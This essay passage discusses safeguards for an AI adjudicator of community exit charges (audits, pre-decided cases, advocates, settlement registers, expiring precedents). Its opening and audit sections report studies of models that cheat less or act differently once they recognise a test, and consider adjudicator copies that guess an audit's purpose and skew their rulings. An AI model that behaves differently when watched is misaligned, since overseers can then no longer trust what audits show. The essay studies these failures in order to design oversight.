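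Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.

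A tentative forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a larger effect from a smaller hint. In one environment that tempted models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

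A copy that guessed the purpose of an order audit could distort the result in either direction. If it guessed that the auditors wanted strictness, it might hold the limit near 0.30 and cause a false alarm. If it guessed that they wanted consistency, it might reach 0.50 whatever the order. Reruns in the true order can help detect copies that aim for strictness, because copies that cannot reproduce the adjudicator's own path are probably behaving differently under audit. These reruns would not detect a copy that aimed for consistency.

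Reasoning can also hide drift. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained on correct advice even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, and its behavior changed noticeably only at 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. An adjudicator trained on its own skewed record might look sound when it reasoned at length, while a cheaper copy that settled routine disputes quickly gave slanted answers. Auditors should test the adjudicator both with and without extended reasoning.

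They should also report results by type of dispute. In Kaplan's experiments, an overall score would have hidden the shift, because only some kinds of behaviour changed. An average over everything the charter covers could likewise hide a shift on exit charges.

### Deciding the gaps in advance

Designers could leave the bloc fewer gaps between precedents to exploit by having the adjudicator decide a range of hypothetical disputes before real ones arrive. Suppose it rules on exit charges of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, permitting those up to 0.30 and forbidding the rest. A reader who follows the nearest precedent would then put the limit at 0.35, which is 0.05 above the correct limit of 0.30. If the adjudicator also followed the nearest precedent, the bloc could raise the limit by winning at 0.35 and then at 0.375, but however many disputes it brought, the limit would stay below 0.40 and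 the error below 0.10. Someone who owns 200,000 would therefore be overcharged by less than 20,000, compared with almost 120,000 if the nearest adverse ruling were at 0.90.

Halving the spacing halves both errors. Eleven levels are enough only if a single number describes each dispute. If notice periods matter as well, the same spacing requires 121 hypothetical disputes, and with five features it requires 161,051. An AI adjudicator might be able to decide that many, but the communities could not check them. The bloc could also introduce a feature that nobody had listed, such as a signed consent form, and argue that no pre-decided case applied.

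*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build small collections of this kind, so that decided cases can guide AI systems alongside general principles. The project started with 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks for a legal strategy. In workshops, 20 legal experts identified the facts that mattered, such as whether children play the games. A language model then wrote versions of each question that varied those facts. In the final stage, members of the public fix cases that make no sense and judge which kinds of answer are appropriate.

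One setting in this process controls how finely the cases vary along a dimension, like the spacing of 0.1 between exit charges. Feng and colleagues were still looking for a way to tell when they had collected enough judgements and corrections. The spacing gives a guarantee for exit charges, but not for a feature like mistreatment, which has no natural scale, so nobody can say how far apart two cases are.

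Some evidence suggests that stored cases improve decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people and language models make judgement calls, such as whether a Reddit community would remove a comment, using either written rules or similar past decisions. Past decisions significantly improved accuracy for four of the five groups whose standards the people and models were trying to match, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. In those four groups, the past decisions had to be binding to help, as people who saw the same cases but could decide freely did not do significantly better than people with rules.

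That result favours giving pre-decided cases real force, but Chen and Zhang treated every stored decision as correct, and a mistaken one would have the same force. Hypothetical disputes also lack people who can describe how a charge affected them, and rulings on them preserve the assumptions held when the adjudicator made them. If education later became so expensive that 0.40 was a fair charge, the old ruling against 0.40 would prevent it. Designers could let evidence from a real dispute override such a ruling, but the bloc could then supply some of that evidence.

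### An advocate for absent communities

A charter could create an office to argue for communities that a ruling will affect but that are not parties to the dispute. The office would resemble the eleven Advocates General of the Court of Justice of the European Union, who belong to the court but do not vote on its judgments, though its task would be more partisan. In cases that raise new points of law, an Advocate General usually publishes an independent opinion on how the judges should decide, and the judges are free to reject it.

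Such an advocate would correct the imbalance in what a ruling is worth to each side. If one ruling decides 20 disputes, the leaver in court has a stake in only one of them, and nobody represents the other 19. The advocate could also make arguments that no party has a reason to make, such as that permitting a charge of 0.34 now will make 0.38 look like a small step. If it had the power to start disputes, it could challenge a charge of 0.31 when every community was waiting for someone else to do so.

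The advocate's office would cost money and slow down every important dispute. It would struggle to decide whom it represents. Some absent communities levy exit charges and others want them abolished, so many questions would require two advocates. Because the advocate would appear in every major dispute, it would become the most experienced repeat player. Its own theory of the charter would accumulate in the record, and the bloc would have a strong reason to influence who held the post. If the advocate were a copy of the adjudicator's model, it would share the adjudicator's blind spots.

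### A public register of settlements

A rule against erasing rulings doesn't stop the bloc from paying to settle disputes before a ruling. A public register of disputes that ended without a ruling would make those payments visible. Each entry would list the communities involved, the charge in question and what the leaver received, but not the leaver's name.

This would give the bloc less reason to settle, because everyone else it had overcharged could ask for the same refund. The adjudicator could also see which charges had led to settlements but no rulings.

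A register would leave some leavers worse off. The bloc values silence, so a leaver who can sell hers may get far more than the 20,000 that a ruling would give her. Some leavers would also prefer that nobody knew they had been in a dispute. The bloc could avoid the register by quietly waiving the charge before anyone complained, or by calling the payment a relocation grant. To prevent this, the register would have to cover every charge that a community reduced or refunded, which would require much more intrusive reporting.

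### Expiry dates and fresh decisions

Precedents could lapse after a fixed time unless the adjudicator renewed them, which would limit how long a lucky win or an early mistake lasts. Suppose again that the bloc has a 10 percent chance each time it argues its point, but that each ruling now governs five disputes, including its own, before it lapses. Over 20 disputes the bloc gets four attempts instead of one, and its chance of at least one win rises from 10 to 34 percent. But each win covers only five disputes, so the average number decided in the bloc's favor is still two.

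Expiry also removes rulings that hold the bloc back. If the only precedent between 0.30 and 0.90 is a defeat at 0.40, the apparent limit jumps from 0.35 to 0.60 when that defeat expires. The bloc can then keep the gap open by settling cases that might fill it. Communities lose security too, because a child's schooling may outlast the ruling that made it affordable. They could keep the old rule for people who had joined or started school under it, but captured rulings would then also last longer.

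The adjudicator should therefore replace a lapsed ruling with a new decision. Every few years, copies of the adjudicator that had not seen the record could decide each recorded dispute again from the charter alone, and the adjudicator would reopen any dispute where their decision differed from its own. In the shuffling example, copies that read the charter as allowing 0.30 would reject all five of the bloc's steps.

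Yao and colleagues tested a similar repair on stored refund and insurance cases. They recorded a quarter of the past decisions wrongly and measured how far this shifted new decisions toward the errors. Random errors shifted new decisions by about 18 percentage points. Errors planted in the cases the search program was most likely to retrieve, as a clever bloc would do, shifted them by about 40 points. When a model first re-decided each retrieved case from its facts, the shift fell to between −2 and 10 points.

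The repair introduced mistakes of its own. Yao and colleagues aimed to remove 70 percent of the distortion from random errors, but the repair removed an estimated 31 to 50 percent on the measure they had chosen beforehand, which counts the checking model's errors. Even when the stored decisions were all correct, re-deciding them changed 22 to 30 percent of new decisions, compared with 15 percent from repeating the original procedure. An adjudicator should therefore reopen a ruling only when many copies disagree with it.

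Re-deciding cases also corrects only wrong rulings. The bloc's win at 0.30 and loss at 0.90 would both stand, because both were right. A slant the model picked up from one-sided commentary would also remain, because every copy would share it.

### The same barriers against a just cause

Several of these measures would have obstructed the NAACP. If an adjudicator set up at the time of *Plessy v. Ferguson* had decided a range of hypothetical cases in advance, it would probably have approved separate law schools, libraries and seats, and Houston would have faced an adverse precedent at every step. An order audit would probably have flagged *Brown* too, because a direct attack on segregated schools in 1935 would very likely have failed. Expiry would have helped the NAACP more, since *Plessy* would have come up for renewal several times before 1954, though the judges of 1916 would probably have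 renewed it.

Audits, registers and advocates mostly add information that a community with a real grievance can use. For example, a public list of everyone the bloc had paid to keep quiet would greatly help a small community show what exit charges do to people. But pre-decided cases set answers that the same community would have to overturn with fewer lawyers than the bloc has.

If designers fear blocking correction more than capture, they should rely on measures that add information, and they should keep pre-decided cases few and easy to displace. When an audit raises an alarm, they should rehear the question with new evidence and equally good advocates on both sides, rather than reverse the precedent automatically, which would have undone *Brown*. A new hearing would delay a just cause and cost it money, which the charter could refund.

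### Who runs the safeguards

Whoever writes the hypothetical disputes has the same power as Dutz and colleagues' litigator has when she can bring any facts she likes. Spacing the disputes evenly along a single dimension removes most of this discretion, but somebody still chooses the dimensions. A list of dimensions that included what a community spent on a leaver but left out what the leaver could afford would favour the bloc before the adjudicator decided anything. The experts in Feng and colleagues' workshops were lawyers and law students from the United States and Britain, and a panel that narrow could easily share an assumption without noticing it.

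Auditors can also choose which results to publish. If an honest audit raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time, someone who runs 20 independent versions has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false alarm to use against a ruling she dislikes. She could also withhold the one version that found real drift. To prevent this, the charter could require auditors to announce their method beforehand, take their random numbers from a public lottery and publish every run.

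The copies also create a risk, because a bloc would want to use them to rehearse arguments and predict defeats. An auditor with unrestricted access could do both for a fee. Engineers could keep the copies on a closed system that logs every question, but the bloc would then have a reason to bribe the engineers.

Dividing control among the communities would help, though any division favours somebody. If each community could submit the same number of hypothetical disputes, a bloc of many communities would submit the most. Giving each side of a question an equal share would require somebody to define the sides. Auditors appointed by communities that disagree about exit charges could at least run the same published procedure separately, and each would have a reason to look for the others' mistakes.
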